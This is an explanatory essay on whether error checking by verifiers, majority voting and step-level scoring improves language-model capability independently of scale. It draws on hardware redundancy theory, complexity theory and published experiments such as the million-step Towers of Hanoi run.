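# Error checking as a source of AI capability: what it adds beyond scale

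## What does it mean to gain ability by checking errors rather than by scale?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, many billions of them in a large model. Developers set the parameters by training the model: they run it over a huge body of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. Scaling a model up means giving it more parameters, more training text, or more training compute, which is the computation used in training. The finished model uses further computation, called inference compute, every time it answers a question.

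A model's average prediction error, or loss, falls predictably as the model or its training data grows, following a power law. If the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, then halving that part takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters. If α is 0.1, for example, it takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many. Doubling the parameters would reduce that part of the loss by only about 7%.

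That is one reason to look for other sources of ability, and detecting and correcting mistakes may be one. In a system that does this, a solver produces candidate answers and a verifier, or checker, judges them. The verifier can be a short program, a second trained model, or the solver itself reviewing its own work (self-verification). A verifier is exact if it never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal mathematical proofs.

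A puzzle from Rafael Harth's early-2025 essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* shows the difference between finding an answer and checking it. Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four consecutive cards each have two neighbours that match each other, while the other three each have neighbours that differ. The task is to find numbers that fit. All zeros fails because every card then has matching neighbours. Six zeros and one other number also fails, less obviously, because the odd card sits between two zeros and makes a fifth match. The sequence 0-1-0-1-0-1-2 works. Finding it takes a chain of small deductions, but a verifier only has to go round the circle and compare seven pairs of neighbours.

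### Irving's proposal

Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed correction as a separate mechanism in a blog post, *Increasingly bizarre typos?*. The attribution rests on *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile on the recruiting site Wellfound that lists the blog as his. The post dates from 2015 or later, because it mentions Deep Dream, an image program that Google released that year. Its examples come from image networks rather than language models.

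Irving notices that when he types, he misspells words less often than he swaps one whole word for another or leaves one out, which suggests to him that the error occurs above the level of spelling. Neural networks that generate images show a similar pattern. They work from general features down to pixels, so an error near the pixels leaves a small blemish, while an error at a higher level can put an extra eye in the middle of a limb. People also make errors at every level, from skipping words to building whole programs on a false assumption or holding mistaken political views for decades.

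Irving thinks many of the biggest mistakes at the highest levels come from blurring together ideas that are only somewhat related. But he also considers this blurring one of the keys to intelligence, and he expects future AIs to do more of it than people do, with looser associations between more distant ideas. He argues that this won't lead to stranger mistakes, because a machine that designs itself can add any amount of error correction. He bases this on theorems about computer hardware, which show that once the parts are good enough, a moderate amount of correction makes errors extremely rare, and on the observation that spotting a bad thought is often easier than having a good one. People have error correction too, but evolution has spread it unevenly, and in many areas they have too little.

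Strictly, this is a claim about reliability, but reliability affects how far a mind can reason. Irving writes that with too many errors, any interesting thought decays into noise within a few steps. A mind that catches its errors can keep reasoning and reach conclusions that no single quick association would produce.

Irving was still drawing the connection in 2026, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The interviewer, Tom Reed, raised the argument that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month would not learn to carry out a plan lasting years. Irving said this confused two timescales. A model might draw up the plan in a week and then carry out each part in less than a week, and if it had learned enough error correction on the short tasks, it could piece the whole together. He did not say that models could already do this. He noted that when models argue back and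 forth with one another, their accuracy decays and their reasoning breaks down after a few steps.

Irving raises the worry that correction will kill off the loose associations that make a mind creative. He concedes that some valuable thoughts presumably do not survive translation into a form strict enough to check, and that a mind with almost no error drops promising ideas before they have had time to develop. The best error rate therefore lies near the boundary between chaos and rigour. Irving compares it to the damping in a heater's controller, where too much makes the response sluggish and too little makes the temperature swing back and forth. He answers the worry by arguing that a mind near that boundary can revisit a thought, make it more rigorous, as a mathematician turns a conjecture into a proof, and remove the errors that remain. He sees no reason to stop short of that for important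 decisions.

The reply works to the extent that loose and strict thinking can alternate, so that strictness does not hinder ideas as they form. It does not help with thoughts that nobody can put into checkable form, and Irving does not estimate how many valuable thoughts are like that. He also concedes that defining "error" in general would amount to specifying intelligence itself. The post argues from flipped bits in a circuit to bad judgements, which are much less clear-cut errors, and offers no experiment to support that step.

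### A missing module or a missing habit

Harth's essay makes a similar division, based on the human mind rather than on hardware. One part of the mind generates thoughts unconsciously, and another assesses them, as when someone mulls over an idea and slowly sees that it is worse than it first looked. Harth argued that language models have a generator that went from subhuman to superhuman in a few years but no specialised assessor, so improving the generator alone brought diminishing returns. The lack of an assessor is most apparent in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before and a single wrong step ruins the chain.

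Harth's own trials with the card puzzle make the strictest version of this claim hard to defend. In April 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but still mostly failed. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were checking their conclusions and going back to try again when a check failed. According to Harth, these systems still had only a generator, so the generator had learned through training to assess its own output. Harth calls this bootstrapping, but admits that the two-part model is vague and underspecified and that sequential reasoning might be a single trick that models master quickly.

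In his 2026 essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Seth Herd treats error checking as a set of habits rather than a module. These habits are metacognitive, meaning that they involve thinking about one's own thinking. Working out three plus negative five is a cognitive skill, while remembering to double-check the logic at the right moments before answering is a metacognitive one, as is pausing in the middle of a hard question to ask what to think about next. Herd hypothesises that metacognitive skills are a major part of the difference between language models and competent people. He thinks most observers miss these skills because practice has made them automatic, much as an expert skier cannot list the movements that go into skiing.

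Herd also has a reason to expect models to lack them. Every sentence of the training text contains grammar. The text also contains reasoning, though a reader has to infer much of it. But it records very little of how writers managed their reasoning, such as when they stopped, doubted a step and went back. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, may help less than hoped if it mostly selects among skills the model already learned from the text. If that is right, adding more text and parameters will produce checking late, and a modest amount of training aimed at checking could help a lot. There is little direct evidence. Herd knows of one study that compares people and models on this point, by Kargupta and colleagues, who found that people manage their reasoning more than models do.

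Metacognition also includes more than checking for errors. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI systems struggle with metacognition, but they mostly mean weighing incompatible viewpoints when no answer is simply right, as in a family quarrel over money. They distinguish this from checking one's reasoning on well-defined tasks, where they think models have at least a rudimentary skill, since on easier problems a model can tell whether a step led in the right direction. Their argument is therefore relevant to Herd's broad hypothesis but has little bearing on the narrower claim about catching errors.

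### Checking as one more product of scale

On the opposite view, checking is not a special source of ability. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who saw early how far scaling would go, describes intelligence in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024) as search over Turing machines, which are idealised programs. A learner with more computing power searches through more and longer programs. Branwen holds that there is no master algorithm behind this, "just a tremendous number of special cases". A new graphics chip trains a smarter network than an old one does, but only because it multiplies faster. Branwen also recounts that the makers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, noticed that they could remove more and more of the explicit look-ahead search and get better models.

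Branwen is talking about intelligence in general. Applied to checking, his view implies that the ability to spot a faulty proof or a broken line of code is one more special case, or several thousand of them, that a model learns as it grows. Larger models would then no longer need a separate correcting mechanism. Yet when Patel asked which of his own tasks a machine would take over last, Branwen named reading essays that AI assistants had written and picking the better one. So even a believer in scale expects machines to take over generating before judging, at least where no exact standard exists.

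Differences in ability among people are also hard to explain by scale. Across species, intelligence rises slowly with brain size and neuron count, roughly as models improve with parameters. Among people, natural brain size varies less than twofold, so a power law would predict only slight differences in ability, yet people seem to differ a great deal. The differences may only seem large because people notice and test for the tasks on which they differ and ignore the vast number that everyone or no one can do. Another possibility is that, near the human level, a tiny drop in loss makes many new tasks possible at once. Differences in brain architecture could also explain the variation, though differences that large should show up in brain scans.

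The explanation closest to Irving's concerns is that harmful mutations, each with a small effect, make neural signals noisier. Noise would damage a long chain of thought far more than object recognition, which the brain does in a single pass, and it would make people with brains of the same size differ widely in how well they solve logic puzzles. This is still a hunch, and even if it is true, it concerns making fewer errors at each step, which is different from catching more of them.

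### Three ways to be independent of scale

Whether a gain from checking counts as independent of scale depends on what one holds fixed. In the weakest sense, the gain needs no larger model. For example, a developer can get better results from the same model by sampling a hundred answers and keeping the one a verifier scores highest. Many methods meet this standard, but it can mislead because it ignores inference compute, and generating a hundred answers takes about a hundred times as much compute as generating one.

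A stricter sense requires that the gain need no more total computation, training and inference together. Suppose a small model costs T to train and c to produce one answer, and a model m times as large, trained on the same text, costs m times as much on both counts. Suppose too that the small model needs k tries, with a verifier of negligible cost, to match the large model's single answer. Over Q questions the small model costs T + kcQ and the large one mT + mcQ. If k is no greater than m, checking is cheaper however many questions come in. If k is greater than m, checking is cheaper only while

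cQ < T(m − 1)/(k − m).

With m = 10 and k = 100, cQ must stay below a tenth of T. The method can therefore save computation for a laboratory with a few hard problems but waste it for a company that answers questions from the public all day.

The third sense concerns where the skill of checking comes from. People write proof checkers by hand, as fairly small programs, and a proof checker is equally exact whether the solver is small or large. Self-verification, however, may depend on the model's size. If only large models can judge their own answers well, checking may improve a large model without changing its size and still do nothing for a small one. The scaling view can fairly easily explain gains in the first sense, and even in the second. A skill of checking that depends little on size would be evidence against the scaling view. Irving's separate mechanism would be such a skill, and Herd's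 neglected habits might be too.

Model size is a better measure of the gain from checking than percentage points, because a rise from 50 to 60 per cent correct might take a slightly bigger model on one test and an enormously bigger one on another. The gain is the number of times larger a model would have to be, without checking, to do as well as the smaller model does with it. This is the m of the calculation above. If a model with a verifier matches an unaided model that has thirty times the parameters, the gain is thirtyfold. Because returns to size diminish, this multiple rises quickly as performance improves. With α at 0.1, a method that improved results as much as a 20 per cent cut in the removable loss would be equivalent to a ninefold increase in parameters. The comparison requires testing models of several sizes on the same questions, and it gives no figure where even the largest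 of them, unaided, does worse than the small one does with checking.

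## Why might catching errors matter so much?

Irving's remark that an error-prone thought decays into noise within a few steps rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The probability that all n steps succeed is then

(1 − e)^n.

If the error rate per step, e, is 1 per cent, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps succeeds 0.004 per cent of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts.

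If a verifier checks every step, catching 90 per cent of the errors and never rejecting a correct step, the solver can retry each rejected step. Out of 1,000 first tries, 990 are correct, nine are wrong and rejected, and one is wrong but accepted. About one accepted step in 991 is therefore wrong, or roughly 0.1 per cent. The 100-step task now succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the 1,000-step task 36 per cent. The solver repeats fewer than one step in a hundred, so nearly all the extra computation comes from running the verifier.

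The gain can also be measured by the number of steps a system can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives that number as about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the probability that each step succeeds and s is the probability that they all do. With s at 50%, the solver in the example manages 69 steps alone and about 690 with the verifier. If step errors fell with model size as slowly as the removable loss does when α is 0.1, cutting them tenfold would take ten billion times as many parameters.

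The error rate per step need not track the loss, though, and Sinha and colleagues use their formula to defend scaling. A larger model's gain in accuracy per step may look trivial on a short test but still let it complete far longer tasks. Compounding raises the value of anything that makes steps more reliable, including a bigger model. To argue for checking in particular, one also has to show that correcting errors takes few resources.

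### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The best-known argument that correction is cheap comes from hardware. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. The simplest ingredient is a vote. Three copies of a part do the same computation, and a voting part passes on the majority's answer. If each copy fails with probability p, then exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the vote is wrong with probability

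3p² − 2p³.

A majority vote among three copies of a part that fail independently reduces an error rate of 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. A vote among three such votes, which takes nine copies, reduces 10 per cent to 0.23 per cent, and a third level, with 27 copies, reduces it to about 0.0016 per cent. Since the error rate shrinks faster at each level, a machine with a million times as many parts needs only slightly more correction per part. But voting helps only if each copy is right more often than wrong. If each fails 60 per cent of the time, the vote fails 65 per cent of the time.

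Voting parts fail too, and that is why there is a threshold. Suppose a signal passes through layer after layer of votes, and each voting part flips its output with probability ε. If the error rate going into a layer is p, the rate coming out is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

The signal's error rate can never fall below ε, the chance that a voter fails, because the last voter may fail. But it need not keep growing as layers are added. With ε at 1 per cent, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, whether the signal passes through a thousand layers or a million. If ε is too large, each layer adds more error than its vote removes, and the error rate approaches 50 per cent. The threshold for ε is one in six in this simplified chain, and lower in a real machine, where parts have to compute as well as vote.

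To get the error rate below ε, von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of wires and took the majority, so that one faulty majority gate spoiled only one wire. If the component error rate is below the threshold, a designer can therefore make errors as rare as desired with moderate extra hardware. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or later proved a similar theorem for quantum computers.

All this requires independent errors, because the formula multiplies one copy's failure rate by another's. Suppose the three copies still fail 10 per cent of the time each, but half of those failures come from a flaw in their shared design that makes all three fail at once. The vote then fails 5.8 per cent of the time instead of 2.8, and even a vote of a thousand copies would fail 5 per cent of the time. Repeated samples from one language model all come from the same parameters, so shared flaws are a serious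 possibility, and a model that judges its own answers may overlook the same things it overlooked when producing them.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried the hardware recipe on a language model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

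Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and made a separate call to it for every move. Each call contained the current arrangement of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. The model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement, which went into the next call. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by three votes.

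If a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, it wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At one error per thousand samples, a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move in a million, and the whole run would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. A lead of three raises that to 99.9 per cent. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total computation grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. If each call made several moves, the computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

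The run finished without a wrong move. It took at least three calls for each move, more than three million altogether, and few moves needed many more than three. Choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models the team considered. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that running the task on a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more than voting did, even if that model never made a mistake, because it would still need a call for every move. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, however.

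The researchers gave the system a lot of help in advance. The prompt contained the complete strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The researchers had also divided the task into single moves, and because they knew every correct answer, they could measure the model's error rate beforehand and use it to choose the voting margin. The model only had to apply a rule to three short lists, which an ordinary program can also do, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to test how reliably a model carries out a plan, so the result is not evidence about whether a model can find one.

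A preliminary experiment with multiplication went a small step beyond this. Copies of the model proposed ways to split a problem into simpler ones, voted on the proposals, and then voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. However, multiplication splits into simpler problems unusually neatly, and nobody knows how many important problems can be split this way.

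The errors in the Hanoi task were close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, no step failed both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers to it, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one, so an illegal move looked like the only legal one. The system also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped to roughly 10 per cent. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where two samples failed on the same step.

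The same method fails on a much shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces a side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, and the prompt again contained the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate near zero on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those moves voting makes errors more likely, just as it does with hardware that fails 60 per cent of the time. Voting raised the success rate from 14 to 76 per cent with 11 pieces a side, but with 12 the rate with voting was only 16 per cent.

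To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model look ahead. If the first votes on a move disagree, their system asks for runs of eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and then votes on the next move using those runs. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. Looking ahead raised the success rate to 56 per cent with 12 pieces a side and to 76 per cent with 13. The system would still miss an error that the model makes every time, because the votes would all agree. Different models mostly failed on different moves, so using a mixture of models might make the errors somewhat more independent.

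### Must step-by-step generation drift?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the same arithmetic to language models in a 2023 talk. Each token a model writes has some probability e of taking the answer outside the acceptable set. The probability that an answer of n tokens remains acceptable is then (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that models of this kind must drift away from correct answers as they write, and that only a major redesign would fix the problem.

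The conclusion assumes that the model is equally accurate at every step and that it never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions for their own formula and then test them. The result is very different if the model can correct itself. Suppose the text goes off track with probability e at each step and, once off track, returns with probability r. In the long run it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time, so the probability of being on track decays towards zero only if r is zero. If e is 1 per cent and r is 10 per cent, the text is on track 91 per cent of the time, however long it becomes.

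This reply suits written reasoning, where a model can detect an earlier wrong line and redo it. It fails for mistakes that nobody notices and actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. In the Hanoi system r was also zero, because each call received only the current arrangement, which did not show whether an earlier move had been wrong. Errors therefore had to be corrected before a move became final.

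The assumption of constant accuracy also fails, but this failure makes matters worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of the first group tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the fifteenth turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

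To test whether mistakes reduced accuracy separately from the growing length of the text, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns at rates they chose. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this tendency of models to err more after seeing their own mistakes self-conditioning. They suggest that training a model to continue text in the likeliest way teaches it to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Catching an early error is therefore worth more than the simple formula implies, because it also makes later errors less likely.

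Scale solved only part of the problem. Larger models kept going for many more turns, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record of earlier turns was free of errors, but they still did worse when it was full of them. Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have been ignoring their mistakes rather than correcting them. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and ordinary models improved when the researchers deleted old turns from the record.

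Voting helped only slightly in this test, even when the researchers allowed it as many tokens as written reasoning used. All the voters at a given turn saw the same flawed record, which probably made their errors less independent than those of the Hanoi calls, which each started fresh. Writing out the reasoning helped much more. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested in late 2025 could not add more than about six numbers in a single turn without it. When they reasoned in writing, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

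A running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of AI agents that had failed on three more realistic tests. They judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They warn that whether a step in such a record was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

### Is checking easier than finding?

A verifier that needed as much computation as the solver and was just as unreliable would offer little. Irving expects verifiers to do better than that, and the reason he gives in *Increasingly bizarre typos?* is that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post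 on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, puts the question intuitively as whether everything that is efficient to verify is also efficient to compute.

The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. A program can check a proposed solution by going through the list once, but finding one by brute force may require trying all 2^n combinations, which is more than 10^30 for 100 variables. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

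Irving states P ≠ NP as a fact, but it is an open question. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons to believe it and notes that neither is a proof. Many people have looked for an efficient method for problems like 3-SAT and failed, and such a method would also solve everything else in NP, which the post suggests is too good to be true.

A stronger conjecture fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that needs only about

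2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O allows for a constant factor, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Fortnow explains the limits of the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Nor does it come close to polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

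Before the refutation, a defender of Irving's view could say that finding a solution to 3-SAT probably takes exponential time, while checking one takes a single pass. Now the defender can say only that every known way of finding one takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. The refutation also weakens the first reason for believing P ≠ NP, because decades without a faster algorithm had seemed to support the refuted hypothesis too.

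The algorithm changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will beat CDCL, the standard practical method, which finds solutions by trial and error. When CDCL runs into a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a condition to avoid repeating them.

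None of this settles whether a language model checks better than it answers. Worst-case theory concerns the hardest inputs as they grow without limit, while a model is given particular questions of moderate size, many of which have structure that a solver can exploit. Finding answers can therefore become much easier in practice without any progress on the theoretical question. If P equalled NP, for example, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI models now find many proofs anyway, without P = NP.

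Even if P = NP, checking an answer could still be easier than finding one. For an input of size n, finding the answer might take n^10 steps and checking it n steps, and both are polynomial. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but not that answering a customer's question or writing a history essay is one of them.

The theory also assumes that the verifier never errs and that solutions come in a form it can check, which many answers do not. A set of values that satisfies a 3-SAT formula is easy to confirm, but there may be no short proof that a formula has no solution. Similarly, a person who does not know when a battle took place cannot confirm the date by looking at it. For some tasks, checking means doing the work again. Sinha and colleagues told their models to verify the running total at each turn and recalculate it from the beginning if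 necessary. This helped ordinary Gemma 3 models at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the extra text filled the space available to them. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking old sums.

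## How much is gained by sampling many answers and choosing one?

A system can check an answer by doing the work many times and comparing the results. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method for this. First, a prompt shows the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Then the model answers the same question many times, choosing tokens partly at random so that each run can follow a different line of reasoning. If it always chose the most likely next token, every run would produce the same text. Finally, a short program counts only the final answers and returns the most common one.

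Wang and colleagues give the example of a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and ask how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM model chose the most likely token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Sampled attempts reached the correct answer, 25, in two ways. One was to subtract both distances from 60, and the other was to place the second stop at mile 45 and subtract 20. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones go wrong in different ways.

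GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that no longer challenges leading models. Sampling 40 answers to each question and choosing the most common one raised the score of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters, went from 17.1 to 27.7 per cent, and UL2, with 20 billion, from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. Gains on common-sense questions were smaller, with PaLM improving only from 79.0 to 80.7 per cent on one test.

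This gain is independent in the first sense, since it needs no larger model, but there is little support here for the other two. Voting removed 41 per cent of PaLM's errors on GSM8K, 13 per cent of LaMDA's and 3 per cent of UL2's. Wang and colleagues also saw smaller gains in smaller versions of LaMDA, so the benefit depended on scale. Voting did not save computation either. A single answer from PaLM, which has four times as many parameters as LaMDA, was right twice as often as LaMDA's vote among 40 answers and used about a tenth of the inference compute. PaLM was also the newer model, though, so size may not explain the whole difference.

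### When does the vote find the right answer?

In a vote among many possible answers, the correct answer wins if it is more common than any single wrong one. It does not need a majority, as it does in the two-way votes used in hardware. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40 per cent of its samples and two wrong answers in 35 and 25 per cent. The vote is right about 70 per cent of the time with 100 samples and 97 per cent with 1,000, and this accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of samples grows.

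Now suppose the model still gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. The vote is right about 29 per cent of the time with 100 samples and 4 per cent with 1,000, and its accuracy approaches zero as more samples are added. Voting is therefore worse than taking a single sample, which is right 40 per cent of the time.

The gains level off once there are enough samples to show which answer the model gives most often. Accuracy then stays at the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples usually brought most of the benefit.

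Accuracy can also rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) call a question easy if the model's most likely answer is correct and hard if some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge 500 factual claims by choosing among four verdicts. For one easy claim, it gave the correct verdict in 67 per cent of samples. For one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict in 34 per cent and a particular wrong one in 56 per cent. As the number of samples went from 2 to 1,000, overall accuracy first improved and then declined. It still declined when the model discarded answers it judged wrong before the vote.

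Voting among more samples can raise a model's score at first and then lower it. Imagine a test with two possible answers to each question, where the model is right in 80 per cent of samples on half the questions and 45 per cent on the other half. A single sample scores 62.5 per cent on average. A vote among nine scores 68 per cent, because it is almost always right on the easier questions and only slightly less accurate than a single sample on the harder ones. With 101 samples the score falls to 58 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as more samples are added, because the vote becomes wrong on nearly all the harder questions. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of samples and could estimate that number from a small set of questions.

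Later work fits this account. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a vote among 32 samples chose correctly more than 99 per cent of the time on questions where most of the samples were correct, which left a trained verifier almost no room to improve. Any substantial benefit from a verifier therefore has to come on questions where the correct answer is in the minority.

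Voting checks for errors only in the way that redundant hardware does, by comparing results. Disagreement among the answers shows that something has gone wrong, but no step examines the reasoning to find out what. Voting therefore doesn't use any advantage that checking an answer may have over finding one.

Agreement among samples provides information that the model's own confidence lacks. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples that agreed on an answer was a good guide to whether it was right. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM gave the solution, adjusted for length, hardly changed accuracy, because PaLM assigned about equal probabilities to right and wrong solutions. But a program can count votes only if it can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

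### Training a model to choose

A few months before self-consistency, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a verifier that reads the solutions, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The same team created GSM8K, which has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 (trained it a little further) on the training problems to make a solver, then sampled 100 of its solutions to each problem. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, which produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. The team then trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a given solution is correct.

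At test time, the solver generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This is best-of-N with N = 100. Unlike a vote, it can return an answer that appears in only one of the 100 samples.

A 6-billion-parameter solver paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues therefore estimated that the gain was equivalent to about a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, the smaller system used about seven times as much compute at inference. The solver wrote 100 solutions and the verifier read each one, which takes roughly as much compute as writing it, so the total was equivalent to about 200 small-model answers. The large model's single answer used as much compute as about 29.

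The result clearly supports independence in the first sense. Whether it supports the second depends on how many questions there are. With k at 200 and m at 29, and assuming both models were trained on the same amount of text, the formula gives the small system a lower total computation as long as answering every question once with the small model takes less than about a sixth of that model's training compute. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the two systems break even when one answer to every question adds up to about half as many tokens as the training text. The large model might also have improved with little extra computation if its answer had been chosen by a vote among a few samples.

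Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from model size alone and estimated that fine-tuning without a verifier would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5 per cent from a solver with 1.3 billion parameters and a verifier. Better training text contributed more to this result than the verifier. Training on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5 raised the solver from 44.6 to 68.2 per cent, and the verifier added the remaining 13 points.

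Cobbe and colleagues found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that these early verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of working through the solution. Accuracy also peaked at about 400 samples and then fell, probably because a longer search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Their evidence on the third sense of independence is mixed. Training gave even the 6-billion-parameter model a useful ability to check, but the 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer training problems before it helped.

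### Scoring each step

A verifier trained on final answers learns to approve solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this by having people mark each step of a solution as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make better use of the labellers' time, they mostly showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the verifier had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

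The resulting step verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step can therefore sharply lower the score of a solution that otherwise looks good. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

Lightman and colleagues used a solver and a step verifier, both built from GPT-4, to solve 78.2 per cent of a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts this at about 8 per cent better than a verifier trained on final answers. The step verifier's lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from exams held after GPT-4's training data had been collected, choosing among 100 samples gave 72.9 per cent with the step verifier,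 63.8 per cent with the final-answer verifier and 61.3 per cent with a majority vote. The correct answer is likely to be in the minority on contest problems, and the step verifier's lead over the vote was largest on American mathematics contests, at 53.2 per cent to 32.8.

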